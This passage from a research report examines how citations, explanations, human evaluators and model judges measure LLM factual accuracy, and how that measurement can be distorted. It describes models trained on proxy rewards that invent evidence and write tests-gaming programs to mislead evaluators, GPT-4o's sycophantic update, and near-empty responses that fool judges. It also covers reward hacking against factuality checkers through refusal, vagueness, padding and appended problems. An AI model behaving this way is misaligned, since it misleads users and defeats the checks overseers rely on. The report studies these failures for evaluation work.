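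Some participants saw answers with colored highlighting that marked where the AI was more or less confident. The highlighting lowered trust whether the marked confidence was high or low. A developer who chose the design that users trusted most would therefore keep the links, valid or not, and drop the highlighting. However, Li and Aral measured people's reported trust, not their ability to tell true answers from false ones.

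In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attached zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers and recorded whether participants checked the citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. Participants who checked citations trusted the answers less, but this may be partly because already suspicious people were more likely to check.

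Votes on live chatbots follow the same pattern. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to label whether each citation in about 800 conversations supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with users' votes almost as strongly as supporting ones, with regression coefficients (β) of 0.273 and 0.285. Users also tended to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia and for those that cited social media or community blogs. After reading some of the rejected answers, the researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for news.

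However, in an experiment by Kim and colleagues on general-knowledge questions, sources made people rely less on wrong answers, according to a summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Both findings can be true if sources help people who use them to check an answer but reassure people who only notice them.

### Explanations of wrong answers

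An explanation is harder to ignore than a link, because the reader has to follow it. Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Four of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems, and they earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong. Each of five groups of 25 participants saw different material alongside the answers.

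| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate. Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but much more for right ones. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, which is what a useful explanation would do. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points mean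 little, and even the 11-point difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

The participants' sense of having understood was unreliable. They rated the one-sided explanations the most helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written them afterwards. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found R1's full reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their verdicts were right less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

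### Training on approval

In all of these experiments, the model's training was finished before anyone judged its answers. Wen and colleagues instead studied what happens when a developer trains a model on a proxy for people's approval. They used two tasks with known answers so that they could compare approval with correctness.

In the reading task, the model chose between the right answer to a question about a passage and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34. The evaluators were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per problem and could run the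 program on their own tests. Both groups were fairly good evaluators with a reason to try, because the researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model, and paid more for correct verdicts.

The models were small open ones, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate example answers and then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

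- For reading, a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study.
- Also for reading, a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers.
- For programming, a reward for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. In a pilot study the evaluators had written 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so this imitated their habits. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as they correlated with each other (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

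The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions in each task from the model before and after this training, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
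| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Questions in the reading task had two options, so both versions had picked the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed. The extra approval therefore came from the arguments. But these questions are probably harder than average, so the rates may not hold for every wrong answer.

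Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the reading run with the task-specific reward, 76% in the reading run with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. The rise was clearly statistically significant in both reading runs (p = 0.003) but borderline in programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten evaluators. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

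Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose far less than it had with the proxies. This suggests that the proxy reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers got through

The evaluators gave reasons for their verdicts, and Wen and colleagues compared these with the outputs. In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the later ones were more convincing. On a question about funding for open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also took real fragments of the passage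 out of context, which could fool even people who looked them up. It argued consistently for one answer, while the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

On one programming problem, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the tests in the dataset. The untrained version's program passed 58% of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. This result is close to what the reward encouraged, since it was based only on passing simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled and had fewer separate, named functions, which made them harder to follow. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on simple tests instead, which the model had learned to pass.

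Reading a model's activations with a probe may not catch such answers. Researchers at Anthropic had built a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.993 on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. Wen and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and tried many settings. It still worked on the sleeper agent, but did little better than guessing on their own model. If a small model doesn't represent that its program is wrong, its activations may contain nothing for a probe to find, so the result doesn't show that the model was concealing information.

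### The re-examination

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). Their review appeared on the ICLR blog track a year after the conference published the original paper. When they re-ran the reading task with the original code, they also found that reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

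The cause was in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens during training, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but none of the story, so they could reward correctness only to the extent that the argument revealed it.

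So the model mostly failed to find the right answer, and the reward mostly failed to distinguish it from wrong ones. Chandna and colleagues read the original results with the general reward as showing that accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options. On this reading, "correctness barely moved" means that the model was nearly guessing at the start and kept guessing, but learned to argue better.

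In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the token limit encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. But in the December 2025 forum version, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in programming.

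They then repeated the reading task with the general reward model and three changes. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and wrote new prompts that had the model reason before answering and specified what the reward model should look for. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose.

The forum version also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say the flaws were part of the design. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate a person with no time to check a long text. They note that popular training software also truncates its inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They also say they didn't prompt the model to deceive anyone or reward deception as such. In their view, using a reward that can be hacked doesn't make the experiment a deliberate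 attempt to produce misleading answers.

The point about intention is fair, but these reward models are a poor imitation of a hurried annotator. A hurried annotator can still search the passage for a name or a quotation, as the evaluators in the human study could, whereas the reward models had no passage to search. The original paper also presents its training as standard practice and doesn't discuss the missing text. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though the language model saw part of it. A reader therefore couldn't have worked out what had happened.

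The re-run also has gaps. It covers only one of the three settings, and nobody repeated the human study. Chandna and colleagues write that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, but another of their runs suggests otherwise. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to guessing and the reward hacking still didn't return, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. They also define reward hacking narrowly, as reward rising while accuracy falls, so a run in which reward rose and accuracy stayed the same wouldn't count.

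### What is left of each side

The study's measurements of human evaluators remain valid. Screened and paid evaluators who had the passage in front of them approved far more wrong answers after the training than before it, although the training hadn't used their judgements. Training on a reward that doesn't track truth can therefore also produce arguments that fool people. The study is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does this, because a competent developer would try not to train a model to answer questions about stories it can't read.

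The re-run supports the more hopeful conclusion that a model with the information it needs may earn more reward by being right than by being persuasive. It does not establish how convincing the remaining wrong answers are. If evaluators approved 70% of them, as they did with the original trained model, they would approve about 20 of the 28 wrong answers in every 100 answers. The corresponding figures in the original experiment are about 22 before training and 35 after. At that rate, a user would be better off overall with the new model but would still have trouble spotting its mistakes.

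### Paid annotators and ordinary users

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products, but through feedback from users rather than from the annotators standard RLHF relies on. The difference matters for factual accuracy because a developer can give annotators sources, instructions and more time, and can test them on questions with known answers. Users usually ask because they don't know the answer, and they often have a stake in what it is.

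OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

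The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

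OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic model. Its standard tests looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users, and the group with the new model seemed to like it. But those comparisons include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the test partly repeated the signal used in training. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

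OpenAI gives no figures for any of this and doesn't say whether ChatGPT's factual accuracy fell, so the episode is evidence about flattery and agreement more than about false claims. It does show how approval can influence both a model's training and the decision to release it. At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress rather than to block releases. It has since promised to treat hallucination as a reason to hold a model back, even when users like the model.

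## Model judges and how their errors distort a score

People can check only a small part of what a model writes, so developers leave most of the checking to model judges, which are language models that score other models' outputs. A judge's prompt contains a question, an answer and marking instructions. The judge replies with a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect", a grade, or a choice between two answers, and the developer reports the average over thousands of replies. The reliability of that average depends partly on what else the prompt contains.

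### What the judge has to go on

Some prompts include a reference answer from an answer key, so the judge only has to decide whether the answer being graded means the same thing. If the reference for Einstein's date of birth is "14 March 1879", the judge should accept "March 14th, 1879" and reject "1880", which requires no knowledge of Einstein. The judge can still score an answer incorrectly if the key is out of date or the question has several right answers.

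Other prompts include retrieved evidence, as in a fact-checking pipeline, and the judge has to work out whether it backs the claim.

A judge with neither must rely on what it learned in training. This is the least reliable way to check facts, because the claims that most need checking are often the obscure ones a judge is least likely to know. The judge has also usually learned from much the same text as the model it is judging, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge is a copy of the model and checks each answer by answering the question again. If the model repeats its wrong answers 70% of the time, the judge will accept about 70% of those wrong answers.

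A model judge may be misled by a wrong answer even when it could solve the problem itself. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judge answers to mathematics problems. It failed in 14 of 20 cases with an ordinary prompt and in 6 when told to solve the problem first. When it solved each problem separately and the researchers put that solution in the judging prompt as a reference, it failed in only 3. GPT-4 could therefore solve most of the problems, but incorrect working in the answers it was judging often misled it.

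Adding evidence doesn't guarantee a better verdict either, as GPT-4.1's poor results with SAFE's searches showed.

### Preferences unrelated to truth

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists known faults in model judges. Their verdicts change with the wording of the prompt, the order in which two answers appear, and the judge's background knowledge. Developers often respond by averaging over several prompts or repeated verdicts. This reduces random variation, but if a judge scores long answers higher under every prompt, their average score will be higher too.

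The preference for longer answers can be large. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues examined AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival. One GPT-4 model won 23% of the comparisons when told to be concise and 64% when told to be verbose. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 42–52%.

OpenAI makes a similar correction to its scores on HealthBench, where a judge marks answers to health questions against lists of criteria. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for that August's versions of the model, deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. OpenAI estimated this correction by running several models at different levels of wordiness.

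| HealthBench | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 characters | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,514 characters | 52.1 | 55.0 |

The adjustment triples the newer model's lead, from 1.2 points to 3.6. The fairer figure depends on why the longer answers score higher, since some of the extra text may be useful to a patient. The right correction also varies with the test. OpenAI deducts 3.92 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Hard, a set of more difficult questions, but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus.

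Style and citations affect model judges as well as people. Benjamin Feuer and colleagues concluded in 2024 that model judges prioritize style over factual accuracy. The same year, Guiming Chen and colleagues found that adding fake references to an answer could change which of two answers a judge preferred. A judge that can't search can't look up references, so invented ones may improve its rating of an answer as much as real ones.

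Developers often use their own models as judges, so it matters whether a judge favors its own writing. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. For Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, the difference was about 25 points. However, GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to settle the question. The comparison with people is essential because a judge may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better.

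### Approval for empty answers

The most basic failure is approving an empty answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes tests of ten "master keys", nearly empty or formulaic responses that don't answer the question. General-purpose judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, often accepted some of these. GPT-4o's false positive rate reached 35% with one kind of near-empty response.

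These judges failed even with the correct answer in the prompt, so providing a reference isn't enough to prevent such errors. A preference for length doesn't explain the failures either, since the winning responses were very short. Judges the researchers trained to resist such responses accepted almost none of them. This is good evidence that developers can close a known loophole, but weaker evidence about loopholes nobody has thought to test.

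An average accuracy figure can hide this weakness. If a validation set contains no empty answers, a judge can agree with people on nearly all of it and still approve empty answers elsewhere. A developer can easily test for the problem by adding responses that are certain to be wrong and counting how many the judge approves.

### From the pass rate to the accuracy

If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can correct the score. Four quantities are enough:

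- a is the true share of claims that are correct.
- s is the share of correct claims that the judge accepts.
- f is the false positive rate, the share of wrong claims that the judge accepts.
- q is the pass rate, the share of all claims that the judge accepts.

The accepted claims consist of correct ones, which make up sa of the total, and wrong ones, which make up f(1 − a). So

q = sa + f(1 − a)

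Solving for a gives

a = (q − f) / (s − f)

The formula works only if s is greater than f, meaning the judge is more likely to accept a correct claim than a wrong one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, where the same problem arises because some healthy people test positive and some sick people test negative.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are correct, and a judge accepts 95% of the correct claims and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 760 correct claims and 60 wrong ones, for a pass rate of 82%. The formula recovers the true accuracy:

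a = (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80

The raw pass rate is only two points too high, but this is partly luck. The same judge would give other models these scores:

| True accuracy | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 88.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

The judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below about 86% and understates it when the true figure is above that. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at that point, which is given by f / (f + 1 − s). The judge also shrinks the differences between models, because each point of true accuracy moves the pass rate by only s − f, or 0.65 of a point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar judge with an s of 0.90 and an f of 0.30, which overstates accuracy below 75% and understates it above.

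### Why training breaks the correction

The values of s and f describe how a judge responds to particular outputs, so they can change when the outputs do. If they stay the same, a developer can measure them once, with a set of trusted labels, and then use the formula to correct the scores of any number of models.

Suppose the developer now trains the model, and the training makes its errors more convincing without making it more accurate. It still gets 800 of 1,000 claims right, and the judge still accepts 760 of those. But it now accepts 120 of the 200 wrong claims instead of 60, so f has doubled to 0.60. The pass rate rises to 88%, and a developer who corrects it with the old value of f gets

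a = (0.88 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.89

Correcting the scores with the old value of f makes the error larger. The raw scores rise by six points and the "corrected" ones by nine, when the true gain is zero. With the new value of f, the formula gives (0.88 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), which is 0.80 again.

The pass rate can't show which has happened. A model that had improved to 89% accuracy, with f still at 0.30, would also pass 88% of the time. Judging more claims would only measure the 88% more precisely. The corrected score is obviously wrong only in extreme cases. If the judge came to accept every wrong claim, the pass rate would be 96% and the old correction would put accuracy above 100%.

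The judge can also hide real progress by becoming stricter. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system raises the true success rate from 63% to 65%. The judge accepts 5% of the bad outputs from both versions and 90% of the old version's good outputs. If it also accepted 90% of the new version's good outputs, the pass rate would rise by 1.7 points. But if it accepts only 87% of them, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, the pass rate falls by 0.25 points. A developer who relied on the judge would reject the better version. The same thing can happen when a judge scores live conversations in a trial with real users, because the distortion comes from the judge, wherever the outputs were collected.

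A three-point change in one of the judge's error rates was thus enough to reverse the result of a close comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports a mathematics case that also shows how a modest remaining bias can make the wrong model appear to win when two models are nearly tied. It recommends that developers justify any decision to use one set of labels for several models. It also recommends publishing the judge's two error rates and, when comparing models, the difference in s − f between the models, with a confidence interval.

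If new labels aren't available, a range is safer than a single figure. In the example above, a developer who believed that f lay between 0.30 and 0.60 could report that an 88% pass rate means an accuracy between 80% and 89%. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and allows those rates to differ between kinds of output. That is useful if, for instance, a judge is reliable about capital cities but often accepts wrong birthdays for obscure people.

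### Fresh labels, and how many

To learn the new value of f, the developer needs trusted labels for a sample of the new model's outputs, including claims that the judge accepted. A team that reviews only rejected claims to save time can find only the judge's false alarms. In the example, it would miss all 120 of the convincing wrong claims.

The labels also have to come from people with the time and sources to get them right. Lee and colleagues' method treats human evaluation as the truth, so if hurried labelers accept the same wrong answers as the judge, the corrected score will estimate how often people approve of the answers rather than how often the answers are correct.

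Developers need few labels to detect a large change in f. A random sample of 100 claims from the new model would contain about 20 wrong ones, and the judge would accept about 12 of those. The 95% confidence interval for f would run from roughly 0.39 to 0.81, which is very wide but excludes the old value of 0.30.

Estimating accuracy is more expensive. When the judge has scored so many claims that chance variation in the pass rate is negligible, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

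[ (1 − a)² × f(1 − f) / m₀ + a² × s(1 − s) / m₁ ] / (s − f)²

where m₀ is the number of labelled claims that are wrong and m₁ the number that are correct. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 times the square root of this. The division by (s − f)² does most of the damage. When f goes from 0.30 to 0.60, s − f falls from 0.65 to 0.35, which alone makes the variance about 3.4 times as large.

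With the judge in the example, a developer needs about 290 randomly chosen labels before training and about 1,080 afterwards for a margin of error of five points either way. Lee and colleagues suggest reducing the number by first labeling about ten correct and ten wrong claims, using them to estimate which kind contributes more uncertainty, and directing the remaining effort to that kind. After training, the best mix would be about 36% wrong claims, compared with 20% in a random sample, and would reduce the number of labels to about 930. However, finding the extra wrong claims also takes work, because somebody has to check claims to learn which ones are wrong.

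Lee and colleagues also give a case in which about 200 labels narrow the full interval to less than ten points. In that case, though, the pass rate is 30% and f is also 0.30, so the estimated accuracy is zero, and their method cuts off the half of the interval that falls below zero. For a developer testing a reasonably accurate model, 200 labels may not be enough.

The developer could also ignore the judge and report the share of labelled claims that were correct. At 80% accuracy, a margin of five points would take about 250 labels, fewer than the correction needs with either version of the model. The correction saves labels only with a better judge. If f were 0.05, it would need about 90.

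All these figures assume that the labelled claims are independent. Claims from one answer often share a source or a misunderstanding, so 250 claims from ten answers provide less information than 250 claims from 250 answers.

### A few labels and many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of a random sample of labels. It starts from the judge's average and adjusts it by the average amount by which the judge was off on the labelled claims. With the newly trained model it would work like this:

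1. The judge scores 100,000 claims and accepts 88% of them.
2. The developer picks 250 of these at random and has trusted people label them.
3. The people find 200 correct, which is 80%. The judge accepted 220 of the same 250, which is 88%.
4. The judge was therefore eight points too generous on this sample.
5. The developer subtracts eight points from the 88% for the full set, which gives 80%.

In this example the two samples match exactly, so the result is the same as using the labels alone. When the samples differ, the judge's verdicts on the large sample correct for some of the chance error in the small one. If the 250 claims happened to be unusually easy, for example, both the people and the judge would probably accept more of them, and the difference between their scores would change less than either score.

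The benefit depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. A later version of the method weights the verdicts, with the weight falling towards zero if they are uninformative. The table compares how many randomly sampled labels each method needs for a margin of error of plus or minus five points, assuming a practically unlimited number of verdicts.

| Method | Before training (f = 0.30) | After training (f = 0.60) |
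|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 250 | 250 |
| Correction formula | 290 | 1,080 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 150 | 240 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 130 | 200 |

The judge saves the developer about 100 labels before training but only about ten afterwards, unless the developer reweights the judge's verdicts. The estimate remains accurate because the labels are for the new model's outputs, but a judge that the model can fool adds little information to them.

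The method works only if the labelled claims are a fair sample. Suppose that before training, a developer deliberately labels 100 correct and 100 wrong claims to measure both error rates well. The judge accepts 95 of the correct claims and 30 of the wrong ones, or 62.5% of the total, when only 50% are correct. Subtracting the 12.5-point difference from the pass rate of 82% gives 69.5%, which is far too low. The correction formula correctly gives 80% from the same labels because it uses the two error rates separately, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Neither method works if the developer uses labels from the old model after s or f has changed.

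### The error rates that developers publish

Developers announce improvements in factual accuracy with most new models, and the figures usually come from a model judge. Some judges grade against an answer key. For example, when Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. Comparing a short answer with a reference is easy for the judge, but the score doesn't measure how often the model errs in a long answer about a medicine or a contract.

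OpenAI has tried to measure errors in answers like those. The table collects its main results since GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | o3 | ChatGPT traffic, with browsing | 12.7% → 4.5% of claims incorrect |
| GPT-5-main | GPT-4o | ChatGPT traffic, with browsing | 12.9% → 9.6% of claims incorrect |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
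| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged by users | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | Three difficult sets | Error rates roughly 60% lower on each |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | Three difficult sets | Over 60% lower on high-stakes prompts, roughly 30% on the others |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, low effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | Error-inducing | 53.6% → 16.7% error rate |
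| GPT-6.1 Terra, maximum effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | Error-inducing | About 22.3% → 4.3% error rate |

The GPT-5 figures come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which also gives the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. That share was 4.8% for GPT-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3, or 78% lower. The share of claims that were incorrect was 65% lower. Both are fair summaries of the same test, and a company can choose which to put in a headline.

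OpenAI used a judge with web access for these tests. According to the OpenAI system card for GPT-5, people who assessed the claims independently agreed with the judge 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is more validation than many developers publish, but an agreement rate can't be used in the correction formula because it mixes s and f. For example, if 80 of 100 claims were correct, a judge that accepted 55 correct claims and no wrong ones would be right about 75 claims and give a pass rate of 55%. A judge that accepted 75 correct claims and all 20 wrong ones would also be right about 75, but would give a pass rate of 95%.

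OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement for ChatGPT's default model from May 2026, is less informative. It attributes both figures to "internal evaluations" without saying who or what did the grading, whether the grader could search, or how anyone checked the grader. The high-stakes prompts covered areas such as medicine, law and finance.

The phrase "fewer hallucinated claims" is also ambiguous. OpenAI says on the same page that the new model's answers are tighter and less wordy. Suppose an old answer contained 20 claims, two of them false, and a new one contains ten, one of them false. The new model makes 50% fewer false claims, but its factual precision is the same. If OpenAI counted false claims rather than calculating the share that were false, some of the 52.5% reduction could come from shorter answers.

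OpenAI describes its method in more detail for GPT-5.6. It used three sets of prompts: fact-heavy prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A judge with web access looked for factual errors, and OpenAI measured both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. OpenAI warns that the prompts are deliberately difficult and the rates don't reflect ordinary use of ChatGPT. The hallucination section of the system card gives no figure for how often the judge agreed with people.

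The user-flagged set contains only errors that somebody noticed, so convincing errors are probably underrepresented. It may also favor newer models. If two models are equally accurate but tend to fail on different questions, a set built from the first model's failures will make the second look better. OpenAI doesn't say which of its earlier models produced the flagged conversations, so it is hard to tell how much this matters. OpenAI continues to use such cases, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes a section on them.

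OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises a "significant step up on factuality and coding" over GPT-5.6 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives the error rates from an internal OpenAI benchmark of prompts that tend to induce errors. Adnkronos' *Al via GPT-6.1 Terra tra riduzione dei costi ed efficienza* describes them as the share of responses containing factual errors. Neither outlet reports who graded the responses. InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) notes OpenAI's caution that the result is specific to the benchmark and may differ in everyday conversations.

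The 53.6% error rate is for the old model at low reasoning effort, and the 4.3% rate is for the new model at maximum effort, so comparing them directly overstates the improvement between models. At matching settings, the error rate fell by about 69% at low effort and 81% at maximum effort. Effort matters a great deal for both models. The old one erred less than half as often at maximum effort as at low effort, and users who run the new one at low effort shouldn't expect the 4.3% rate.

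Part of a reported improvement could come from the judge missing more errors. Suppose a judge never marks a correct claim as wrong, and let f be the share of wrong claims it misses. The error rate it reports is then the true error rate multiplied by 1 − f. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported rate was about 0.4 times that of GPT-5.5 Instant. If f was 0.30 for both models, the true error rate also fell by 60%. If f rose from 0.30 to 0.48, about as much as it did for human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming task, the true error rate fell by 46%. If f rose from 0.30 to 0.72, the true error rate did not fall at all.

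A change that large seems unlikely when the judge can search the web, so much of the improvement is probably real. But the statistical significance that OpenAI reports for Sol doesn't confirm this, because a significance test that takes the judge's verdicts as given accounts only for chance in the sample. A few hundred trusted labels for each model would help considerably in determining how much of the improvement is real.

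The judge's false alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose only 1% of a model's claims are wrong, and the judge catches 70% of those but also wrongly flags 3% of the correct ones. The reported error rate will be about 3.7%, and roughly four out of five flagged claims will be correct. If the next model made no errors, the reported rate would fall only to 3%.

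## Training a model against a factuality checker

A factuality checker's mistakes do more damage when developers use its score as a training reward. If they only use the score to compare finished models, the results may be wrong, but the models don't change. Training on the score teaches a model whatever the high-scoring answers have in common, whether that is accuracy or something else.

### Four ways to raise the score

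A developer can reward a model for factual precision, which is the share of an answer's claims that the checker labels supported. The model can raise this score by getting more facts right, but also in four ways that don't help the reader.

A model trained against a factuality checker can raise its score by saying less. An answer with one correct fact scores 100%, as does an answer with fifty, but it is much easier to write. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a small model with five published methods for improving factuality. One of them, FAITH, learns from short answers to quiz-like questions. When asked to write biographies, the FAITH model averaged 0.6 claims per biography and had the highest precision of all.

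Refusing to answer takes this further. Another of the five methods, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so declining scores better on average unless the model is more than two thirds likely to be right. Small models are rarely that likely to be right on obscure questions, and in every run that used KnowRL's published learning rate, the model collapsed into refusals.

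A model trained against a factuality checker can score well by saying only safe things. "Einstein was an influential physicist" is harder to get wrong than the year he won the Nobel Prize. A strict checker strengthens this incentive. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results, had already labeled. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training on such labels penalizes true facts that a quick search doesn't find, which are often the ones a reader couldn't easily have found.

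A model trained against a factuality checker can add true facts that don't answer the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe a model from their early experiments that was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes is best known for defending John Lennon against deportation. The model wrote that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

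Finally, the model can exploit the checker's mistakes. In a mathematics experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), a model learned to append a different problem to its answer. The reward model graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. Subtler cases are harder to measure because researchers usually don't know the true score of each output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks for which a program can compute the true score exactly. Training on a checker that was too lenient led to lower true scores than training on the exact score in every repeat of the experiment, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them.

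A more accurate checker would give the model fewer mistakes to exploit, but even a perfect one would give full marks to a short, vague or irrelevant answer if its claims were true.

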